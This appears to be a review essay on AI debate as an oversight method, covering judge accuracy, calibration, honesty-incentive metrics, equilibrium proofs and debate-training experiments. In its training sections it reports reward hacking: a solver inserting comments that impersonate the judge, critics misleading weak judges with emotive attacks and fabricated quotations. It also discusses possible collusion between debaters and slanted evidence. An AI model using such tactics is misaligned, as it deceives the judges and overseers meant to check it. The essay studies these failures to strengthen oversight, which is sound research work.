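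Elasky and colleagues suggest that for debate to help, the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections, not merely summarise them. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic was present. Since neither condition was met in these cases, the experiment can't show whether missing just one would be enough to spoil a debate. Elasky and colleagues also worked out the conditions from the same five pairings they use them to explain.

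Another of their tests gives it some support. When they replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model that was debating, the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate scored about the same, but consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 because the better judge needed less help. The gain also depends on the wording of the judge's prompt, and was 7.3 points when the original judge had a simpler one.

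Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the verdicts, and judges did as well when they saw only the critic's opening statement. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. These results are better evidence for using an independent critic than for having two AI systems argue back and forth.

Using macro-F1 instead of accuracy can change whether a result appears statistically significant. In a side experiment, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant for the small Qwen3-4B judge. Macro-F1 fell by 5.6 points (p = 0.003), but accuracy fell by only 2.4 points (p = 0.087), which most researchers would report as not significant. Debate's three main successes don't depend on macro-F1 alone, because in each one debate also reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10.0 points, with little change in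 how often they rejected right ones.

### Final accuracy or improvement?

A judge who answers correctly after a debate may have already known the answer. Experimenters can account for this by testing an unaided judge separately, or by asking the same judge before and after the debate.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, did the latter with factual claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged claims after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant.

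| Judges | Debate: before, after | Consultancy: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of mainstream judges and sceptics by almost the same amount from where they started, 6.9 and 7.0 points. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures are the gaps in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The 4.7-point gap for sceptics was not statistically significant.

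*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar experiment on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and about half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

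The change in judges' accuracy was 18.8 points better with debate than with consultancy, but their final accuracy was only 8.9 points better, because the judges assigned to debate started about 10 points lower and had more room to improve. The percentages imply roughly 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other, so a gap of 8.9 points could easily be due to chance. The study is reasonable evidence that people learn from debates, but weaker evidence that they end up more accurate than they would after a consultancy.

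The results for AI judges were mixed. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite significant. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change.

The contrast in the paper's title therefore depends on measuring improvement. GPT-5.2's final accuracy as a judge was 90.4%, far above the people's 57.6%. Most of the AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate had little room to raise their accuracy and plenty of room to lower it. Carro and colleagues tried to put them in the same position as the people by instructing them to hold true or false general beliefs, which lowered the larger models' starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. GPT-4o then gained 7 points from debate and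 Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, but the gains for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were small and not significant, and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps a false belief after a debate may simply be following its instructions.

Final accuracy is the better measure for choosing a judge. To find out what debate contributes, one needs the change in accuracy and a comparison group that started at about the same accuracy.

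### Calibration

A lucky guess and a confident right answer count equally towards accuracy. Debate could still be useful if it left judges no more accurate but better at recognising when they might be wrong, because people could then review the doubtful verdicts. A defender of debate could therefore answer a null result on accuracy by pointing to calibration.

Researchers score a judge's stated confidence in several ways. If a judge gives probability *p* to the answer it picks, the *Brier score* is (1 − *p*)² when the answer is right and *p*² when it is wrong, so lower is better. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, so it is at most zero and higher is better. A judge gets the best expected result on either score by stating its true confidence. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts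 with similar stated confidence.

Suppose two judges are each right 70% of the time. One always states 0.70 and the other always states 0.99. The first judge's average Brier score is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

and the second's is

0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.99² ≈ 0.29.

| | States 0.70 | States 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.29 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.29 |
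| Log score, base 2 (higher is better) | −0.88 | −2.00 |

Someone who knows nothing and always says 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −1. The overconfident judge does worse on both measures, despite being right 70% of the time. Calibration error has the opposite weakness, because a useless judge can score well on it. A judge who flips a coin and says 0.5 every time has a calibration error of about zero. The Brier and log scores avoid this by rewarding accuracy as well as calibration, so they can improve even when calibration doesn't.

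With human judges, debate has usually improved calibration where it has improved accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' study, the calibration error was 0.11 for debates between people and 0.17 for consultancies. Khan and colleagues found lower Brier scores with debate than with consultancy, and their human judges tended to be underconfident in debates. In non-interactive debates, 65% of the human judges' verdicts had a stated confidence of at least 75%, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. The AI judge in the same study was overconfident under every method. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places and was more than 98% confident both times.

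Rahman and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Part of that difference reflects accuracy. A judge who was right 70% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would score 0.21, and one who was right 60% of the time and always reported 60% confidence would score 0.24. The debate judges scored 0.021 worse than the first figure and the consultancy judges 0.095 worse than the second, so debate seems to have reduced overconfidence too. But even the debate judges only narrowly beat 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5.

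Measuring judges' calibration hasn't turned any of the null results positive. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues let judges state their confidence or abstain. Under the original incentives, which favoured answering at 60% confidence or more, judges who read the arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right than judges who read none. Under stricter incentives, which favoured abstaining below 75%, they gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one after the counter-arguments, the same ratio as judges who had read no arguments. Kenton and colleagues compared their methods by accuracy, so a score based on confidence might still change their mixed results.

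For the GPT-4 debaters in Michael and colleagues' study, the log score makes the null result look worse. The study's version of the score subtracts 0.05 each time the judge asks for another round. It averaged −1.20 for debate and −1.16 for consultancy, so judges would have scored higher by answering 0.5 at the start and stopping. The penalty explains part of this, but even without it, the judges' final probabilities were hardly more informative than their initial ones. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates, but their confident mistakes lowered their score about as much as their right answers raised it.

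On one calibration measure, AI debate had the lowest error of the four conditions, including debate between people. For this measure, Michael and colleagues counted the probabilities that judges gave after every round, not only the final ones. They didn't treat the result as a success, because the low error seemed to come from the many rounds in which judges were still only 50% to 60% confident.

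## Should debate be judged by the incentive it gives to be honest?

Judge accuracy measures how often a judge is right after hearing today's models argue, but debate began as a proposal for training models. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game in which two copies of an AI debate before a human judge, and one's win is the other's loss. Training rewards the winner, so after enough games the AI should learn which answers win. People could then ask it questions without holding a debate.

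The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, training would settle at a *Nash equilibrium* in which both players tell the truth as convincingly as they can. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Both players may give the same answer, so neither has to lie.

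### What did the early papers plan to measure?

Those who now want to judge debate by its incentives can point out that this aim predates the first null results with human judges by four years, though the history of the metric is less clear-cut.

In the only experiment Irving and colleagues reported, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, an image classifier. One program claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total. The researchers fixed these roles in advance because, if the honest player beats every liar, honesty must be the best strategy. They reported an "honest win rate" of 88.9%, counting an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With six random pixels and no debate, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. The honest win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar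 didn't have to commit to one wrong digit.

The paper's abstract presents the same 88.9% as the classifier's accuracy, which is also correct because the judge is right whenever the honest player wins. The experiment is therefore no precedent for preferring one metric over the other.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed measuring a debate's design by the accuracy of the answer that wins when both debaters play as well as possible. This is still a measure of accuracy, but of the answers a fully trained AI would give. They also showed that honesty can depend on the length of the debate. In their simplest model, each debater reveals one true fact per round, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, *N* rounds are enough, because an honest debater can reveal them all.

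With fewer rounds, the true answer can lose. Suppose there is only one round, and the question is whether an even number of three fair coins landed heads. The judge learns how only two of the coins landed, so still thinks the chance of an even number is 50%. A debater who gives the true answer therefore loses to one who answers "50%".

Researchers who measured judge accuracy also knew that training was the real aim. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk reviewing the experiments so far, Michael (2024) said that judges were becoming more accurate but that the goal was to train models to be truthful. In a forum comment on the study by Kenton and colleagues, Fabien Roger asked whether an AI trained to be as convincing as possible does best by arguing for what it believes. Roger noted that the study hadn't tried to answer this, and that doing so would probably require training models. The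 incentive argument therefore wasn't invented to save debate from bad results, but nobody had turned it into a metric for comparing oversight methods.

### Three cases for the agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed such a metric in 2025, the *agent score difference* (ASD). Experimenters run an oversight method twice on each question. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and *p*ₜ is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. In the other it argues for the false answer, and *p*f is the probability the judge then gives to the false answer. The metric is

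ASD = log *p*ₜ − log *p*f.

If the AI's reward is the logarithm of the judge's belief in whatever it argued for, the ASD is the extra reward for arguing for the truth. The two probabilities come from different runs, so they don't have to add up to one. The table uses natural logarithms and assumes the judge's beliefs are the same on every question.

| Case | *p*ₜ | *p*f | ASD | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
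| Consultant argues for a random answer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 50% |
| Judge trusts whatever the AI chooses | 1 | 1 | 0 | over 90% |
| Simultaneous debate, judge undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Simultaneous debate, judge leans towards the truth | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 | 100% |

In the first case, the judge always ends up favouring the consultant's answer, which is right half the time, so the judge scores 50%. But the judge believes the consultant more when it is honest. If the consultant knew the right answers and training taught it to exploit this, it would always tell the truth, and the same judge would always be right. Someone defending consultancy could therefore fairly object to the 50% score. Roger had made a related argument in a 2024 post, *Open consultancy*, which holds that letting an untrusted AI choose its answer can work if developers train it to be as convincing as possible.

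The second case is the imagined OpenTrust procedure, in which the AI would score just as high by lying, so the ASD is zero. The accuracy figure comes from Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems.

Real people also tend to defer to AI systems. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people to answer questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half first read its arguments for both answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong. An incentive metric would count that improvement because it reduces the reward for a false answer. It would also count any loss of trust in the model's right answers. In a second study, people who checked the model's answers online became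 more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

The bottom two rows matter most for a defender of debate. In a *simultaneous debate*, the debaters write their statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. If the debaters are identical, the judge reads the same transcript whichever of them we treat as the AI under test. Let *q* be the judge's belief in the true answer. Then *p*ₜ is *q* and *p*f is 1 − *q*, so

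ASD = log(*q* / (1 − *q*)).

The incentive to be honest is positive only if *q* is above 0.5, which is also when the judge picks the right answer. The share of questions on which honesty is rewarded therefore equals the judge's accuracy. If a simultaneous debate leaves the judge at 50% accuracy, it also rewards honesty on only half the questions, so changing the metric doesn't improve the result.

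The average ASD can be positive even when an AI has an incentive to lie on many questions. Suppose the judge's belief in the truth is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the other half. The judge's accuracy is 50%, but the average ASD is about 0.90 because the judge is more confident when right. An AI that could tell the two kinds of question apart would still learn to lie on the second kind. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should also look at the worst ASD, since a single harmful action by a very capable AI might cause a disaster.

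### A small experiment with prompted liars

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the metric on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each paired with a plausible wrong answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The researchers calculated the ASD from Brier scores rather than log scores because a logarithm becomes infinite when a probability is zero. On this scale, 0 means no incentive to be honest and 2 is the maximum.

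| Method | Average ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

With an unaided judge, the AI's reward depends on how closely its answer matches what the judge already thinks. The single-argument method imitates ordinary training on human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers without hearing from an opponent. Debate did best, and neither the number of turns nor whether the debaters made their statements simultaneously or alternately made a significant difference.

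The gap between debate and the unaided judge is smaller than it may look. For an unaided judge or a simultaneous debate, the Brier version of the ASD equals 4*q* − 2, where *q* is again the judge's belief in the true answer. The unaided judge therefore gave the true answer an average probability of about 81%, and simultaneous debate raised this to about 85%. This improvement was measured with only one judge, on 100 questions that the judge found fairly easy.

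The unaided judge's high score also shows why the ASD needs a baseline. An AI rewarded for agreeing with this judge would mostly tell the truth, because the judge mostly knew the answers. On questions where the judge was wrong, the same reward would teach the AI to repeat the judge's mistakes. An oversight method should therefore get credit only for raising the ASD above the unaided judge's score, preferably on questions the judge can't answer alone.

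Consultancy did far worse than a single argument. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute this to the conversation between judge and consultant, which they think made the judge easier to manipulate. But they also told the consultants, and not the AIs in the other methods, that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. The experiment can't separate the effects of the conversation and this instruction.

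They also report that the incentive to be honest was larger when debaters were more persuasive, which would be encouraging if it held for future systems. They measured persuasiveness by the score an AI could expect if it tended to argue for whichever answer would score higher. In a simultaneous debate, that score and the ASD are both calculated from the probability the judge gives the true answer. If this probability rises from 0.80 to 0.85 for any reason, both measures go up. Part of the association therefore comes from how the measures are calculated, and with only five versions of the AI, it is weak evidence about what happens as models improve.

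A more basic limitation is that the researchers told the AIs when to lie. They acknowledge that all such results depend on current models being able to imitate honest and dishonest behaviour reasonably well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when defending positions they believed, and it treats this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the models may also have been less persuasive when arguing for things they thought false because they had little practice at it. Rewarding them for winning would give them that practice, which might shrink the advantage of honesty. The advantage might also grow, since opponents would get practice at exposing lies.

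Another assumption is that the debaters will really oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which tested how oversight changes as judges and debaters become more capable, lists this assumption as a limitation of its debate experiment. If two copies of a model cooperated to deceive the judge, a score from debaters prompted to oppose each other would not reveal it.

### What do the equilibrium guarantees assume?

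Theorists study the incentive without asking any model to lie. They define a game and try to prove that honest play wins. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, and a claim about how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. The judge can't count them, but can follow these steps:

1. Alice states the total for the whole range and the total for its lower half, which also fixes the total for the upper half.
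2. If the overall total is false, at least one of the halves must have a false total, and Bob points it out.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until only one number is left.
4. The judge checks whether that number is prime.

For a range of about a trillion numbers, this takes around 40 rounds. A false total always leads to a false claim that the judge can check, so Alice does best by telling the truth at the start. This only works if Bob knows which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result for debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real AI has.

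A debater with limited computing power may be unable to find the flaw in a long dishonest argument. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids it for a restricted class of problems. It proves that the debater arguing for the correct answer can get a higher expected payoff than its opponent, even with limited computing time. This resembles a positive ASD, but the proof covers every possible opponent, while an experiment covers only the dishonest debaters that researchers managed to prompt.

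*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) extended such guarantees to more problems. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers, a majority, support some conclusion. If the conclusion lacks majority support, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are false examples. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. Alice must then defend her claim about that paper by breaking it into smaller claims, until the judge can check one directly.

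If the claims went five levels deep, Bob would have at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom, so the debate would need many repetitions. But checking every claim could mean checking 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion. If Alice claimed support from only 50 papers, one mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check them all. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that an argument depends too much on individual pieces of evidence.

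In this game, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it works whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol for the same problems guaranteed only that each dishonest strategy had some reply that beat it, and only on average across questions. The right reply could depend on the dishonest strategy in a complicated way. Li and colleagues argue that training is more likely to find a dominant strategy.

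Their guarantee assumes that the problem can be broken down suitably into smaller claims and that the judge answers the smallest ones reliably. It also doesn't show that training will find the honest strategy. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then start losing to a debater that lies again. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training has converged. A high ASD in untrained models is a reason to expect training to push towards honesty at first, but it can't show where training will end up.

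Honesty in debate would also be only one part of an argument for using an AI. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving (2025) sketched one based on debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes their sketch as connecting success in debate to honesty, with further assumptions about training and deployment. Those assumptions would still need a separate defence even if an ASD result were convincing.

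### An honest debater can still choose what to reveal

Holland and colleagues object that even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, a debater can influence what else the judge comes to believe. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. A debater can prove this with many pieces of true evidence. If it also wanted the judge to blame poor maintenance, it could choose the evidence that suggests this and still win.

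They show the effect in a mathematical version of debate. Alice defends a claim about the output of a long random computation by reporting, at each step, the probability that the next bit will be 1. Bob can challenge any report that seems wrong, and the judge then checks it by sampling. Suppose Alice also knows a hidden fact unrelated to the verdict. She raises every report by a small amount Δ if the fact is true and lowers it by Δ if it is false.

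If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is a number of at least 150 that depends on how sensitive the computation is to small errors, Alice's chance of winning barely changes. Over *T* rounds, the leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until the transcript reveals a fixed share of what there was to learn about the hidden fact. The leak in this model is slow, because with *d* at 150, Δ has to stay below 1/2,400, and Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. The theorem doesn't cover debates in ordinary language, which would have far fewer rounds but leave much more room in each statement for choosing and framing the evidence.

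Switching from judge accuracy to the ASD doesn't help here, because both depend only on what the judge believes about the question under debate. A debater can get the same score on either metric whether they prove that the bridge is unsafe with neutral evidence or with slanted evidence. To detect the difference, researchers would have to measure the judge's beliefs about other questions too, such as who was to blame.

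As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a run of reports that all lean the same way, even if each is accurate enough by itself. When the correct answer is "yes", an unbiased Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose bias is large enough for the check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. Longer runs expose smaller biases but give the judge more to check. The proof covers only a constant bias, so a debater whose bias varied might escape the check.

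## Did training debaters bear out the incentive argument?

A defender who judges debate by its incentives is predicting what training will do. If honesty helps debaters win, an AI trained to win debates should give more true answers as training goes on. It should also do better than an AI trained to convince the same judge without an opponent. Experiments that only prompt debaters can't test this, and neither could the first training runs, because researchers assigned the debaters their answers.

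### Early runs with assigned answers

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) used QuALITY's reading questions to train debaters and a judge, all based on Claude 2, and hid the story from the judge. Two copies of the debater each wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and training rewarded whichever argument the judge preferred. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. In a talk about this work, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman said the system was getting better at finding the truth even as dishonest debaters became more effective.

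However, Radhakrishnan had also trained the judge on the correct answers. The two accuracy figures come from different stages of the judge's training, and each averages over all the debaters, weak and strong. The rise therefore reflects improvement in the judge rather than in the debaters. For any given judge, accuracy did not depend strongly on the debaters' skill.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debater, a small Llama 3 model, wrote two versions of each speech, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, but their training did not improve judge accuracy. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while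 the consultants increasingly repeated themselves.

The debates were simultaneous and the debaters were identical, so judge accuracy was also the share of questions on which honesty was the winning strategy. The 4-point rise is therefore modest evidence that training can strengthen the incentive to be honest. It doesn't show that any debater became more honest, since each still had to defend the answer it was assigned.

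### Letting the AI choose its answer

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study from August, trained an AI that picks its own answer. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing the task better, for example by talking the judge into accepting wrong answers. Each debate had four steps:

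1. Alice, the generator, writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. Bob, the critic, reads it and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times, independently, on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles and learned from both. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The debating model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

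In the single-player baseline, Alice faced the same judge without Bob. This is close to a trained version of open consultancy, where the AI argues for whatever answer it chooses. Another run used the answer key to reward Alice, which gave a rough ceiling. The debate and baseline runs used the key only for measurement.

The main metric was the share of held-out problems that Alice answered correctly. Kenton and colleagues also tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). It uses the same counts as the F1 score (TP, FP and FN), along with TN, the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects:

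MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

An MCC of 1 means the judge is always right, and 0 means its verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The study treats a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

The MCC is closer to a measure of incentives than judge accuracy is. Suppose Alice solves 70 of 100 problems and faces one of two invented judges:

| Judge | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Judge accuracy | MCC |
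|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 95% | 68% | 0 |
| Harsh | 20% | 5% | 42.5% | 0.19 |

The lenient judge is more accurate but gives Alice no incentive to be right. The harsh judge rejects most right solutions, but it is four times as likely to approve a right solution as a wrong one. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is positive only when the judge approves right solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones. It still measures Alice's incentive imperfectly, because a judge could get a positive MCC by approving everything on easy problems and rejecting everything on hard ones.

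### What changed when Alice had an opponent

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| Judge, with Bob | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. After Alice's accuracy peaked, training without Bob kept raising her rewards while her accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With Bob, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. This difference was more important than the 45% because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that keeps working if they train for too long.

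Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice still took mathematical shortcuts but did not develop the same tricks.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. This is the study's most direct evidence that rewards can overcome an inclination to mislead. But Alice also stopped following the instruction when she had no opponent, so the result doesn't show that debate was needed. A prompt is probably also easier to override than a deceptive habit a model has learned.

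Peak accuracy was 2 points higher with debate. Pooling three baseline runs and four debate runs gives a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but the paper acknowledges that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower training alone could have delayed reward hacking. However, Alice and Bob both seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy did not drop afterwards. A baseline trained equally slowly would be a better check.

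### Giving up on a better judge

Kenton and colleagues say their goal was reducing reward hacking and improving Alice's accuracy, "rather than boosting judge accuracy". Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. After training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer from each debate, so it is acceptable for Bob to lie as long as his critiques push Alice towards correct solutions.

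The new metric fits the original proposal, in which people could question the trained AI without holding a debate. It also changes the verdict. A debate that only stops a judge from getting worse would be a null result if the goal were a better judge, but here it led to better answers. Debate could still have failed on the new metric, because the researchers could check every answer against the key.

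Debate training did fail in preliminary runs that didn't limit the length of Bob's critiques. Bob wrote more and more, and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Alice's accuracy collapsed. The successful runs limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions.

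Whether debate rewards the truth therefore depends on the rules. A short limit may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Even without an answer key, developers could notice a critic that wins nearly every debate, but they might miss one that misleads the judge less often.

Even with the limits, Bob was far from honest. Under one version of his prompt, he was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and early on he often did. By the end of training he rarely conceded, because his reward depended on Alice losing. He found real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems.

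### Better answers from a misled judge

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers improved even though the critic exploited the judge. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model to solve competition mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Debate raised accuracy more than training without a critic, but less than training with rewards from the answer key. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, the methods gave similar results.

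In the longer version of the debate, the weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. It would even agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the final speech, when the other side could no longer reply.

Answers can improve under such a judge for the same reason that the harsh judge in the table gives Alice an incentive to be right. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above their average, so a low approval rate does no harm if correct attempts still tend to score higher than wrong ones. Judge accuracy would have been misleading about this run, which supports the defender's complaint about the metric.

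The result is only preliminary support for debate. The plots show a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the problems were too easy for the model, which they think is why Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens. Accuracy might also have fallen with more training. Carro and colleagues, who cite both studies, consider the exploitation of judges an open problem.

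### Does the critic need to learn?

The incentive argument relies on an opponent that gains by exposing lies. If an untrained critic works just as well, the benefit comes from the criticism itself, and training two debaters against each other matters less.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, investigated this without training any models. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker Qwen model judged every pairing. They could then imitate training by choosing, from say ten solutions, the one that did best with the judge, and imitate a trained critic by choosing the critique that most damaged each solution.

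On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone made accuracy worse, and adding an ordinary critique fixed this. On visual puzzles, the judge's opinion alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On both tasks and on formal proofs, choosing the strongest critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. Critiques helped more than extra thinking time on the programming problems and puzzles, but not on the proofs. In a follow-up analysis posted under the article, averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped considerably, but picking the most damaging critique mostly did not.

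| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Training | Training | Choosing among samples |
| Tasks | Hard mathematics | Easier mathematics | Code, puzzles, formal proofs |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens | 1 to 3 paragraphs |
| Effect on answers | Higher peak, little decline | More accurate than without a critic | Usually more accurate |
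| Effect of a stronger critic | Misled the judge unless kept brief | Misled the judge | Little change in accuracy |

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about untrained critics. In their preliminary runs, debates with a frozen critic did no better than the single-player baseline. They take this as evidence that Bob has to learn alongside Alice.

The two findings may be compatible. An untrained critic might be good enough when Alice gets 10 or 20 attempts at a question, but fail once she has learned, over thousands of training steps, tricks that work on every question. Choosing among samples can't reveal such tricks, as Gould and colleagues acknowledge. They also used only 28 questions in their main experiments and don't consider their result conclusive. A full training run with an untrained critic, on the same tasks and with the same length limits, would give better evidence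 than either study has.

### Beyond problems with an answer key

All this evidence on answer accuracy comes from tasks that researchers could check, but developers want debate for tasks they can't, such as open-ended research or summarising very long documents. A judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one when there is no calculation to verify. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. That would replace the answer key with another proxy metric, which researchers would also have to justify.

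Even on mathematics, accuracy is not the same as honesty, because Alice may have become better at solving problems without becoming more willing to report what she believes. To separate the two, researchers would need questions the model can already answer but has some reason to answer falsely. The test with instructions to give wrong answers comes closest. Wells and colleagues say they would have preferred to measure honesty but found it harder to define.

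The gap between debater and judge was also small. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% on problems of which the judge could solve 66.7% alone, and the two models belong to the same family. Kenton and colleagues did weaken the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. Hacking began sooner with this judge, but letting Alice answer Bob's critique brought accuracy close to its level with the normal judge. That is encouraging, although Bob fabricated quotations and Alice replied in capital letters. A person supervising a far more capable AI might fail in ways that neither judge did.

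### Can debaters learn the honest strategy?

Players may not learn to be honest even when a game rewards honesty. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report such a failure with a version of debate designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. A *prover* splits a claim into smaller ones, an *estimator* gives each a probability of being true, and the prover pursues the one the estimator seems most wrong about. After training with small Llama models, the estimator was hardly better calibrated and the prover's rewards stayed near or below zero.

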